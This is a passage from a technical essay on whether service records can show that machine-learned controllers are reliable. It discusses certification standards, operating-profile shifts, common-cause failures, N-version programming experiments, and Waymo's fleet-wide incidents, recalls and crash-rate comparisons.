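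Mutuel and colleagues also propose their own minimum periods for software or hardware at four levels. Level A covers failures that could be catastrophic, and level D covers those with minor effects. To compare several of these requirements on a common scale, the table shows the failure rate that a failure-free record of each length could rule out.

| Rule or proposal | Service required | 95% upper bound with no failures, per million hours |
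|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, ASIL D | 1.2 billion hours | 0.0025 |
| ISO 26262, ASIL C | 120 million hours | 0.025 |
| IEC 61508, second of four levels | 30 million hours | 0.1 |
| EN 50129, two highest levels | 1 million hours | 3 |
| Proposal for the FAA, level A | 1 million hours | 3 |
| Proposal for the FAA, level B | 10,000 hours | 300 |
| European air-traffic software, second-highest level | 8,760 hours | 342 |
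| Proposal for the FAA, level C | 100 hours | 30,000 |

For level D, the proposal asks for just over one hour. These periods are short because of an assumption about the reused part. The underlying formula is

hours required = C/P

where P is the highest acceptable failure probability per hour for the whole system, and C is the reused part's contribution to that failure. For catastrophic failures P is one in a billion, so a period of one million hours implies that C is one in 1,000. The periods for the other levels imply the same value. That may suit a minor component, but a learned controller that sets the fuel flow could account for most of the system's failures. With C close to 1, level A would require a billion hours.

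Mutuel and colleagues offer this scheme as an alternative to a more detailed method that follows existing guidance. In the detailed method, applicants answer questions about the product, its environment and the quality of the data, and most paths through the questions lead them to discard the service history. In 2016, certification projects considered service experience only for level D hardware, and not for software.

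### Fixed configuration

A model that stays frozen in service can meet this condition, but its configuration includes more than its weights. The sensor calibration, the code that scales the sensor readings, the compiler and the chip can all affect the output. For example, two chips may round the same calculation differently, which could change a borderline decision.

Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, consider "proven in use" as one of five ways to make a learned component comply with existing safety standards. Their version requires an identical program on an identical chip, with at least a year of records, and a learning system could not meet this requirement.

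If only the chip changes, engineers can run recorded inputs through the old and new computers and compare the outputs. If a million randomly chosen inputs produced no significant difference, engineers could be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million would. But in service each fuel flow affects the next set of readings, so small differences can build up over time. To check for this, engineers would also need to run the new computer on an engine or a simulator.

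### A known environment

Even for conventional software, a good service record can be misleading when conditions change. The Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software from Ariane 4, including an alignment function that served a launch sequence no longer in use. Ariane 5's greater horizontal acceleration caused an error in a number conversion, which shut down both the backup and the main guidance computers. The rocket destroyed itself on its first flight, in June 1996.

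Schäbe and Braband assume that the software worked on all 116 Ariane 4 flights, some of which came after that accident. Even that record supports an upper bound of only about 2.6% on the probability of failure per flight. More Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault, because Ariane 4 did not fly the kind of path that triggered it.

Ferrell and Ferrell think a study of the planned flights could have found the Ariane problem. They are less confident about the US Patriot missile system, whose clock error grew as it ran. Its designers expected crews to use it against aircraft for hours at a time. When a crew left it on for days to defend against missiles, the error contributed to its failure to intercept one.

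A machine's operating profile can also change while its location and job stay the same. The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One of its faults appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, which took practice. Schäbe and Braband estimate that the machines had given about 50,000 treatments before the first overdose. That record would have supported an upper bound of six failures per 100,000 treatments, but only for operators who typed at the same speed.

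Assessing a new environment is harder for a learned controller because its developers usually cannot identify the limit that matters. An engineer can look in a conversion routine for the largest acceleration it will accept, but cannot read such a limit from a network's weights. DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, calls for evidence that service covered the relevant combinations of inputs. Dividing each of seven engine readings into ten ranges gives ten million combinations, even before accounting for how the readings change over time.

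A hypothetical controller shows how much the operating profile can matter. It fails once per million hours in common situations and once per 1,000 hours in rare ones. If s is the share of time it spends in rare situations, its failure rate per million hours is

(1 − s) × 1 + s × 1,000

| Share of time in rare situations | Failures per million hours |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 2.0 |
| 1% | 11 |

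If rare conditions rise from 0.01% to 1% of the operation, the failure rate increases tenfold with no change to the controller. The new rate exceeds the FAA's turbine limit of ten per million hours, although 99% of the operation is the same as before.

The original service record would probably give no warning. A million hours of it includes only 100 hours in rare situations, and there is a 90% chance that the controller had no failures in those hours. A hundred hours without a failure can rule out only rates above about 30 failures per 1,000 hours. If rare situations made up 1% of operating hours, a rate that high would cause 300 failures per million hours overall.

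Showing that the controller fails no more than once per 1,000 hours in rare situations takes 3,000 failure-free hours in those situations. Accumulating them would take 30 million hours in the original service and 300,000 in the new one. Deliberate tests could supply them much sooner, but only if engineers know which situations to test. They might think of wet snow, but not of a combination of ordinary readings missing from the training data.

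Where engineers can identify the situations, they can measure a failure rate for each one and recalculate the total for the new profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply a similar idea to the inputs of a trained classifier. They divide the possible inputs into small cells within which the correct label should not change. They then estimate how often each cell will occur in use and what share of its inputs the model gets wrong. The overall chance of a misclassification is

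Σ (share of use in the cell × share of wrong answers in the cell)

If the profile changes, the analyst can update the shares of use and keep the misclassification rates. Dong and colleagues tried the method on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. It is a promising replacement for counting hours because it tests the model around each input as well as on inputs that have already occurred. However, the shares of use are least certain for rare inputs, and the method estimates a rate of misclassification rather than a rate of control failures.

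Another option is to restrict the conditions in which the controller operates. Burton expects that many learned systems will need such limits before anyone can argue convincingly that they are safe. A monitor can enforce limits that designers can define, such as those on temperature or altitude. It can also reject inputs that differ from the training data, but designers would then need evidence that it recognises such inputs.

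### Recognisable failures

Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect failure detection before a service record can be used statistically, meaning that every failure is noticed and nothing else is counted as one. For a conventional engine control, engineers can come close to this by recalculating the fuel limits from the recorded readings and checking whether the output stayed within them. For a fully learned controller, they have no independent formula for the right fuel flow, so a slightly wrong value may never be recorded as a failure.

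Engineers also have no complete list of failure modes to check the record against, so they cannot tell whether it contains every important kind of error or only those someone noticed.

An analyst can judge a controller by whether its results stay within limits, like the bounds Burton uses to define safe behaviour, instead of comparing its outputs with a correct answer. For example, an engine controller might have to keep turbine temperature below its limit and reach the requested power within a set time, provided the sensors meet their specification. Separate instruments can check these results, but they won't detect a poor decision that happened to do no harm, so the analyst still needs another way to find near misses.

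Two independent checks can help estimate how many events go unnoticed. Suppose automatic limits flag 40 events, engineers separately reviewing the same hours find 30, and 20 events are in both groups. The engineers found half of the flagged events, so they probably found about half of all events, which puts the total near 60. The two checks together found 50, so about 10 went unnoticed. The true total will be higher if both checks tend to miss the same errors, as is likely when a wrong output looks plausible.

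### Complete reporting

Learned controllers have an advantage over conventional systems, whose service histories often depend on people to report problems. Ferrell and Ferrell describe many ways this reporting fails. Users find a workaround and stop reporting the fault, vendors do not ask for repeat reports, and some vendors leave out problems they found themselves. Analog Devices adds that a backup can hide a failure, and that units counted as in service may be spares in storage.

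An automatic log avoids most of these problems. Seven engine readings taken ten times a second amount to about 250,000 numbers an hour, or roughly one megabyte, so an operator could easily keep all of them, along with every output.

A car with several cameras produces far more data, and its developer may have to choose what to save. If only hard braking or low model confidence triggers saving, the software will not record a confident mistake that causes no sudden movement. The developer can look for such mistakes by also saving randomly chosen periods. Saving 1% of a million hours would give engineers 10,000 hours to review. If they found no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would still be 300 per million hours. Random samples of that size are therefore better for finding mistakes that the triggers miss than for demonstrating a very low failure rate.

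### Limited modification

Schäbe and Braband also take the cautious view that a repaired program usually needs a new service record. With conventional software, engineers can sometimes keep part of the old record by tracing which functions a change affects and arguing that the history of the others is still valid.

That argument is much weaker after retraining. Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that the whole system then needs validating again, because engineers struggle to find the root cause of a trained model's wrong output and cannot analyse the effects of retraining in detail. The proven-in-use rules therefore encourage developers to leave known faults in place so that they can keep a long service record.

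Frequent updates also limit how much evidence each version can accumulate. If the fleet of 4,000 vehicles receives a new model every month, each version runs for about 1.2 million hours. With no failures, that supports an upper bound of 2.5 failures per million hours. Reaching the 12 million hours in the ISO 26262 example would take ten months without an update.

If developers confine retraining to one component and set fixed limits on its outputs, the service history of the hand-written parts is more likely to still apply after an update. They can test the retrained component in every situation where earlier versions failed, and in a fresh random sample of situations in case it has lost some abilities. These tests do not make the earlier versions' operating hours count as hours on the new model. How much credit those hours deserve after an update is a separate statistical problem.

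### Parts whose records remain useful

Records of past failures in sensors, wiring, actuators, power supplies and mechanical backups remain useful if the new system includes the same parts and works them no harder. The analyst should check the workload. If the old controller moved a stepper motor twice a second and the learned one moves it six times, wear that used to take 9,000 hours could take 3,000. For that motor, the analyst should measure exposure in movements rather than hours.

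A sensor's failure rate may carry over to a learned controller even though the effects of its failures do not. A conventional controller might not respond to a drifting temperature signal until it crosses a limit, while a learned one might respond to every small change. Engineers can test how the learned controller responds by feeding it typical sensor faults from the service record, such as drift, noise and a frozen reading.

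A hypothetical fleet of helicopters has had 20 losses of power control in four million hours. Parts that will stay in the new system caused 14 of them, and the old computer and its software caused the other six. The retained parts have an observed rate of 3.5 failures per million hours, with a 95% upper bound of about 5.5. If the limit for the whole system is ten per million, the new computer and its model can contribute up to 4.5. Demonstrating that they meet this limit takes about 660,000 hours without a failure of either.

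The old record makes the trial's result more informative but does not shorten the trial, since a trial of the complete system would need only 300,000 failure-free hours. Over that time, the retained parts would probably cause one failure on average, with only a 35% chance of causing none. A perfect learned controller would therefore fail the shorter trial about two times in three. In the longer trial, the failure of a retained part, such as a broken wire, would not count against the controller. Overall confidence would be slightly lower, however, because the analysis combines two 95% bounds, which are both correct only about 90% of the time.

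The old decision function's service record does not carry over, because the new function works differently. The fraction of failures that the old system's checks detected doesn't carry over either, because it depends on how well the checks match the failures. Range checks may catch most failures of a conventional control but miss most bad outputs from a trained model, because those outputs can stay within range, as the false throttle signal on the Bell 407 did.

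Using the old detected fraction for a learned controller could seriously underestimate how often power control is lost. In the previous section's example, a detected fraction of 95% gave 12 losses of power control per million hours. If the system detects only half of the learned controller's failures, the same calculation gives 30.

Engineers can measure a new detected fraction by inserting wrong outputs and counting how many the monitor catches. If it catches 59 randomly chosen errors in a row, they can be 95% confident that it detects at least 95% of errors of that kind. The result depends on whether the inserted errors resemble the ones the model makes, so the best source is the model's own mistakes from testing and service.

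A mechanical backup's failure rate carries over to a learned controller more easily than the pilot's success rate in using the backup. When the old controller fails and the fuel valve freezes in place, the pilot takes over a steady engine, but a learned controller might hand over while power is changing quickly. Simulator trials with the new controller's failures would therefore provide better evidence of how often pilots can take over successfully than past takeovers from the old one.

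### Why conventional software may be no better

Learned controllers may be at little disadvantage here, because conventional software rarely satisfies these conditions either. Past and future inputs to an operating system are difficult to match, and Ladkin and Littlewood also report that Linux leaves some memory uncleared at start-up as a source of random numbers. Restarting it therefore does not return it to the fixed state that the standard calculation assumes. The restrictions that Mutuel and colleagues found in aviation applied to conventional software, well before machine learning could have been the reason for them.

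This is a good argument against holding a learned controller to a standard of service evidence that other software does not meet. But gaps in the service record matter more for a learned controller, because engineers have fewer other ways to examine a trained model. For conventional software, service history is usually only part of the case, since engineers can also review the code, trace it to the requirements and test each limit.

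Learned systems often record far more than the machines they replace, because developers need the data for training. This advantage comes mainly from the recorder, since a conventional electronic control could keep the same log. Any comparison should therefore give both systems an equally good recorder.

Detailed logs are still valuable because developers can use them to measure the operating profile, which they often had to assume when working from older service histories. If the same frozen model stays in use under the same conditions, a complete automatic log could be stronger evidence than decades of repair forms for a conventional control. For a new use, the size of the log matters less than whether it includes the new situations.

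### What machine-learning standards ask for

Older safety standards are of little use for trained models. Morikawa and Matsubara noted in 2020 that IEC 61508 recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults, and that existing standards had no concrete requirements for safety-related learned components. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard, fits better because it covers hazards caused by a system that performs inadequately even though no part has failed. It requires developers to set numerical acceptance criteria and to choose test targets that show whether the system meets them. Burton argues that directly measuring the failure rate will usually not be enough, and that developers also need evidence about the model's weaknesses and the safeguards around it.

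ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It calls for a structured safety argument and includes measures for monitoring the system after release. Field data can show that an assumption was wrong or that the training data was incomplete. This use of field data differs from a proven-in-use argument, in which a long enough service record can replace some of the development evidence.

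The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) took a similar approach in its March 2024 guidance on machine learning. Applicants have to decide before approval which operating data they will record, and use those data to keep checking the safety assessment. Neither this guidance nor ISO/PAS 8800 sets a number of service hours that would excuse a developer from the rest of the safety work. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on more formal specifications for trustworthy artificial intelligence.

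Two other documents were still in preparation at the end of 2025. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE were drafting a joint aviation standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which focuses on how developers build and verify models trained before service. ISO/IEC 22440, which follows a 2024 technical report, was to provide requirements and guidance on functional safety for systems that use artificial intelligence. A developer who wants credit for past service would need to check the current editions of both and, before the fleet starts operating, agree with the regulator on what to record.

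## Failures shared by every machine running the same software

A twin-engine airliner can usually land on one engine, so the main concern is losing control of both. The FAA's limit for losing control of one engine amounts to a chance of 1 in 100,000 on a one-hour flight. The FAA squares that figure to get the chance of losing both, which is 1 in 10 billion, well below its limit of 1 in a billion for catastrophic failures.

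Squaring is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one control makes the failure of the other no more likely. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables both. If p is the chance that one control fails and β is the share of failures that come from a shared cause,

chance of losing both ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

If β is only 1%, the chance is about 1 in 10 million, which is 1,000 times the squared figure and 100 times the FAA's limit. Almost all of it comes from the first term. To stay within the limit, β has to be below about 0.009%, or one shared failure in every 11,000. Demonstrating that from service records at 95% confidence would take about 33,000 control failures, none of them shared. At one failure per 100,000 hours, that many failures would take 3.3 billion engine hours.

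The FAA therefore asks designers to look for shared causes directly. Its examples include false air data reaching both engines, a fault spreading along a data link between them, and one engine's failure interrupting the other's electrical power. Designers can deal with these by separating wires and limiting how far one engine's data can affect the other. Separation does not help if both engines run the same flawed control program, because they receive similar air data, which may trigger the flaw in both within moments. The FAA relies on its software development requirements to control such flaws.

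### Programs written by separate teams

Designers can try to avoid a shared flaw by having different people write the program for each channel. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports the 27-program experiment mentioned earlier, in which Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Nine students in Virginia and eighteen in California each wrote a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

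Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times as often as would be expected if they failed independently. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one Californian program failed on all of those tests too. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3.

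Voting still helped on average. The published counts imply that a majority vote among three programs picked at random would be wrong on about 37 tests in a million, compared with 702 for an average program alone. That is a 19-fold improvement, whereas independent failures would have given more than 600-fold. Some combinations were no better than one of their own programs. At least two of programs 3, 8 and 20 were wrong on the same test in 325 or more cases, while program 8 was wrong on 323 tests in total.

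About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program, and many came from parts of the problem that are easy to get wrong. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

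The programmers were students, none of the programs was longer than 1,004 lines, and the experiment covered only one problem. Supporters of the technique criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of these critics of misstating their work. Knight and Leveson had originally drawn a moderate conclusion, that several versions may be worth having but their combined reliability may be lower than the theory predicts.

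Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculate how much the independence assumption matters in the three-version example described earlier, with each program running once a second. If the failures are independent, the chance that a majority fails during an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

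These numbers don't carry over to trained models, whose mistakes have different origins. Two networks trained on the same recordings will both lack examples of anything the recordings missed, even if separate teams designed them. Training them on different data or giving them different sensors should help, but engineers would have to measure how much. They could run both models on the same labelled inputs and count the inputs that both get wrong. If each model is wrong on 1% of 100,000 inputs and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about ten. If both are wrong on 200, they share a fifth of their errors. The inputs would need to include many rare situations, where gaps in the training data matter most.

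Language models have also made it much cheaper to write several versions of a conventional program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes renewed experiments with the idea. The versions' mistakes may still be correlated, particularly if one model writes all of them.

### One release in thousands of cars

Driverless taxis usually have no second, differently written driving system, and thousands of cars may run the same release. Consider a hypothetical fleet of 4,000 cars, each running ten hours a day, in a city that has a major power cut about once a year. The fleet runs for 14.6 million hours a year, and its chance of having no major power cut in the first year is 37%. If that happens and nothing else goes wrong, the usual formula gives an upper bound of 0.2 failures per million hours. But if every major power cut strands 800 cars, the long-run average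 is 55 failures per million hours.

The formula's arithmetic is correct, but treating each car's hours as a separate test is a mistake, because the fleet was not tested in a power cut during any of those hours.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has had several failures that affected many cars because they shared the same software or support system. The table compares three of these failures, using Waymo's reports to regulators.

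| Event | Trigger | Vehicles | Detection | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco power cut, December 2025 | Dark traffic lights across nearly a third of the city | 829 in the affected area | A surge in requests to remote staff from about 5 p.m. | Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m., then added alerts and a way to mark blackout areas |
| School buses, September to November 2025 | Stopped school buses, after a software update | 3,067 | Monitoring found the first known event on 22 September; engineers found the cause in October | New software reached all vehicles between 5 and 17 November |
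| Freeway construction zones, April and May 2026 | Closed ramps and lanes | 3,871 | Company reviews of events on three dates | Waymo restricted freeway driving, then updated the software between 16 and 29 June |

The vehicle counts measure different things. The power cut figure covers cars that operated in the affected area, while the figures for the two recalls cover cars that had the defective software, most of which may never have encountered the conditions that trigger the fault.

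### The power cut

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote employee and waits for the reply before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on 20 December and that the procedure had worked in smaller outages. In a later filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported no notable problems during the first few hours. Then requests arrived faster than usual, replies slowed, and some cars stayed at the intersections.

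A hypothetical example shows why experience with smaller outages could be misleading. Suppose 20 employees can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. If 400 cars each send four requests an hour, about 27 arrive each minute and the staff keep up. With 800 cars, about 53 arrive each minute and a queue forms. It grows until about 200 cars are standing still, each waiting five minutes. The other 600 then send 40 requests a minute, which the staff can handle. The software and the staff's performance are the same in both cases. Waymo has not disclosed its real staffing ratio, according to a summary of a March 2026 hearing published by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

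That summary also mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure seems to be a count of stops rather than cars. Waymo logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help, but only 829 cars operated in the area. Ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. The car eventually drove on by itself after more than 96% of them, so someone had to move the car in at most 64.

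The effects reached beyond the passengers. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, because the suspension did not immediately clear its cars from the streets.

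Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, described the stalls to Fortune (2025) as a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. That diagnosis is reasonable, but an analyst should still count the stalls as a failure of the service. The design relied on remote staff to resolve uncertain cases, so those staff are part of the system.

### The two recalls

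In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the school-bus failure to a software update dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. The software already had a feature that moved the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so it sometimes wrongly judged that a car waiting for a stopped school bus was blocking the bus. The car then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

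The feature had been in service before without causing this behaviour, so more miles on the previous release would not have revealed the problem. Waymo reported no collisions and 12 related traffic citations. It found the first known event through its own monitoring, but the correction did not reach the last car until eight weeks after that event. In the meantime, NHTSA opened an investigation in response to media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

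CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that the Austin school district recorded another violation on 1 December, two weeks after the last car had received the update. The recall addressed one particular mechanism, so this violation may have had a different cause. A count of every bus encounter after the update would be more useful than knowing that all the cars had received it.

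The construction-zone failures had more than one cause. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the fleet's awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or both. Better information about planned closures would not necessarily correct the weighting of other hazards.

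Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, after starting the software update. Passengers could use the freeway service again from 29 July, first in Phoenix, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*.

### Counting occasions instead of miles

For a failure that depends on a citywide power cut, the unit of exposure is one citywide power cut. If the fleet has come through n of them without failing, the earlier formula for systems used on occasion puts the 95% upper bound on the chance of failing in the next at

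1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After two successes, the bound is 78%, however many miles the fleet drove between them. Two successes are too few to rule out a high chance of failure, but they don't show that the fleet will probably fail next time. Ten successes would lower the bound to 26%, and 59 would lower it to 5%. A company operating in ten cities, each with one major power cut a year, would need about six years to collect 59, and the software would have to stay the same throughout.

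The 7,000 dark signals are still useful evidence on a narrower question, which is how well a single car crosses one. Even for that, they count for less than 7,000 independent trials, because they shared the same afternoon, streets and overloaded staff. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for grouped data:

effective number of trials = m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of crossings in one power cut, and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, which is zero if they are independent and one if they all succeed or fail together. With ρ at 0.01, 7,000 crossings give about as much information as 99 independent ones. A million would give only as much as 100, so beyond a certain point the analyst learns more from a second power cut than from extra crossings in the first.

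The construction-zone events need similar treatment. The 13 events fell on only three dates, and cars that met the same closure on the same day were probably responding to the same signs and cones. If all 13 events were independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be 1.6 times the observed rate. If there were only three independent occasions, it would be 2.6 times. Grouping by date is a judgement, because closures on the same night can be unrelated and events on different dates can share a cause. Analysts should therefore publish the time and place of each event so that others can group them differently.

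Calculating a failure rate per closure also requires a count of the closures that the cars handled correctly. The recall report gives only the failures, but a company with complete logs could supply that count.

A serious weakness of counting by trigger is that someone has to list the triggers. On 4 July 2026, several Waymos needed towing in San Francisco after their batteries ran out in heavy holiday traffic, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed*. An analyst who had started counting power cuts after December would have had no category for this. In both events, a citywide disruption kept many cars on the road in conditions that the company had not planned for. A broader category, such as "citywide disruption", would have included both and provided more occasions to count, but a success in one kind of disruption is weaker evidence about the others.

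### Remedies and their limits

Operators can test for some shared failures without waiting for a real emergency. To prepare for another blackout, a company could send its remote staff as many requests as a full fleet would produce and measure how long they take to reply. San Francisco's agencies want companies to rehearse emergencies with them, on paper and, where requested, on the road. Such exercises can produce evidence in weeks that would take years to gather in ordinary service. However, they only cover disasters the planners have thought of, and they may leave out complications such as jammed streets.

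A staggered release limits how many cars an update can affect before anyone notices a problem. Suppose an update mishandles one school-bus encounter in 500, and the first 100 cars to receive it together meet 100 stopped school buses a day. After 15 days, the chance of at least one failure is 95%. A trial held during the school holidays would not test how the update handles school buses. A trial should therefore end after a set number of encounters with each important trigger, rather than a set number of days or miles.

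No practical trial is long enough to reliably catch a flaw whose trigger occurs once a year. Staggering a release also doesn't help with flaws that the old and new versions share. The construction-zone recall, for example, covers software going back to March 2022. When the new release is a correction, a gradual rollout keeps the faulty version in service for longer. The last of the 12 school-bus citations was on 14 November, nine days after Waymo began installing the correction. A company has to weigh the delay of a gradual rollout against the risk of sending every car a bad correction at once.

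Another remedy is a dissimilar backup, which works on a different principle from the main control, like the hard-wired system that backs up Sizewell B's software. In the example at the start of the section, shared failures gave a 1 in 10 million chance of losing both engines. A dissimilar backup that worked 99 times in 100 would cut that chance to 1 in a billion. This assumes that whatever disabled the main controls does not affect the backup's chance of failure.

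Waymo's remote staff differed from the software in almost every way, but the blackout that left the cars needing help also overloaded the staff. A small group of staff may serve hundreds of cars, whereas an engine's mechanical backup serves only that engine. A shared backup needs enough capacity for the highest simultaneous demand, or each car needs a way to manage without it, such as a simple function that moves the car out of the intersection and parks it.

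Stopping when something seems wrong is a common backup, but it suits some machines better than others. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two separately written programs control the signals, which turn red if the programs disagree. A stopped train is usually safe, but a stopped taxi may block an ambulance even if its passenger is safe, and hundreds of stopped taxis can block a district. Comparing two programs also fails to catch a mistake that both make.

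### One correction for every car

Shared software can spread a failure across a fleet, but it also lets a company reduce the risk for every vehicle after a single incident. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo encountered floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected that the water might be impassable, but the car only slowed down and kept going. That same day, Waymo restricted where and when all 3,791 of its vehicles capable of driverless operation could drive, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

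Faults in mechanical controls can't be fixed across a fleet that quickly. When a fatigued lever breaks in one helicopter's fuel control, mechanics have to check the same lever in every other helicopter, and some will fly for weeks before they are inspected. Human drivers can't be corrected that quickly either, since other drivers learn very little from one driver's mistake in a flood.

Fast correction is most valuable when it restricts what the cars do, because keeping them off flood-prone roads is much easier than training them to assess water. Such a restriction also reduces service, and it depends on someone predicting where the floods will be. Waymo was still developing the permanent remedy when it filed the recall report in May.

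## Measuring learned controllers already in service

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around five US cities. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. In a separate study of an earlier part of the record, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, estimated that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*).

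| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | 50.0 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Type of crash | Any reported injury | Serious enough to report to the police |
| Waymo crashes | About 183 | 64 |
| Waymo crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference | 82% lower | 68% lower |

Waymo's published rates and differences imply the figure of 183. The IIHS study is only partly independent because it relied on Waymo's mileage and on crash reports that Waymo files with NHTSA. It used its own selection of crashes and its own human benchmark, and those choices have a large effect on the result.

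### Which crashes count

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving their automated vehicles. Until June 2025, they had to report almost any physical contact. Human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage.

To make the two comparable, Teoh and colleagues first reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents, since companies often filed several reports on the same crash. They then removed incidents that happened off public roads, under manual driving, or without a real crash, such as contact with a parking-gate arm. For the remaining 736, they read the company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, disregarding the car's expensive sensors and well-known brand. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for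 159, of which 64 involved driverless Waymos.

The table shows how much depends on that judgement.

| Driverless Waymo crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| All crashes in the sample | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

The last row is an unfair comparison, because more than half of human crashes are never reported to the police. Choosing between the first two rows is harder. The companies noted police involvement in 16% of the crashes that the researchers judged not reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the "yes" cases. Those percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 that Teoh and colleagues counted. Officers can attend a crash without filing a report, so the true number could be above or below 159, though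 Teoh and colleagues conclude that their count is, if anything, too high. Raising Waymo's count by the ratio of 180 to 159 would still leave its rate about 64% below the human one.

Written descriptions are a weak basis for deciding whether a crash is reportable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to make this decision from the descriptions in a larger set of crashes, running to August 2026. A separate field named a police agency for 512 of these crashes, but the model classified 240 of the 512 as not reportable, nearly always because the company's description didn't mention the police.

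Using the need for a tow as an objective threshold creates a different bias. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, and 159 in which the other vehicle did. The automated vehicles were usually stationary when something hit them, so they should not have suffered more damage. They were probably towed more often because companies tow any car that cannot resume driving by itself, even after a light knock.

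Waymo avoids most of these problems by counting crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, which companies must report under every version of the order. It excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked, because police records do not list such vehicles as participants.

The rates being compared must also count the same thing. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A taxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing its rate with 1.9 would make its cars look almost twice as dangerous as they are. Both studies count crashed vehicles.

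### Choosing the human benchmark

Waymo raises its human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates people do not report, counting each reported crash as 1/0.68, or about 1.47, crashes. Without the adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's advantage from 82% to 74%. The 32% is a national estimate, and reporting habits may differ in Waymo's cities. Teoh and colleagues leave the human rate unadjusted and instead remove the Waymo crashes that a human would probably not have reported.

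Both studies exclude freeways and use crashes involving human drivers from the same metropolitan areas, but they treat geography within each area differently. The table compares their benchmarks in injury crashes per million miles. The first column of figures comes from Teoh and colleagues, the second applies the 32% correction to those figures, and the last two come from Waymo.

| City | Human drivers, whole urban area | With correction | Waymo's human benchmark | Waymo's cars |
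|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.36 | 2.00 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 1.75 | 2.57 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.44 | 2.12 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 1.28 | 1.88 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

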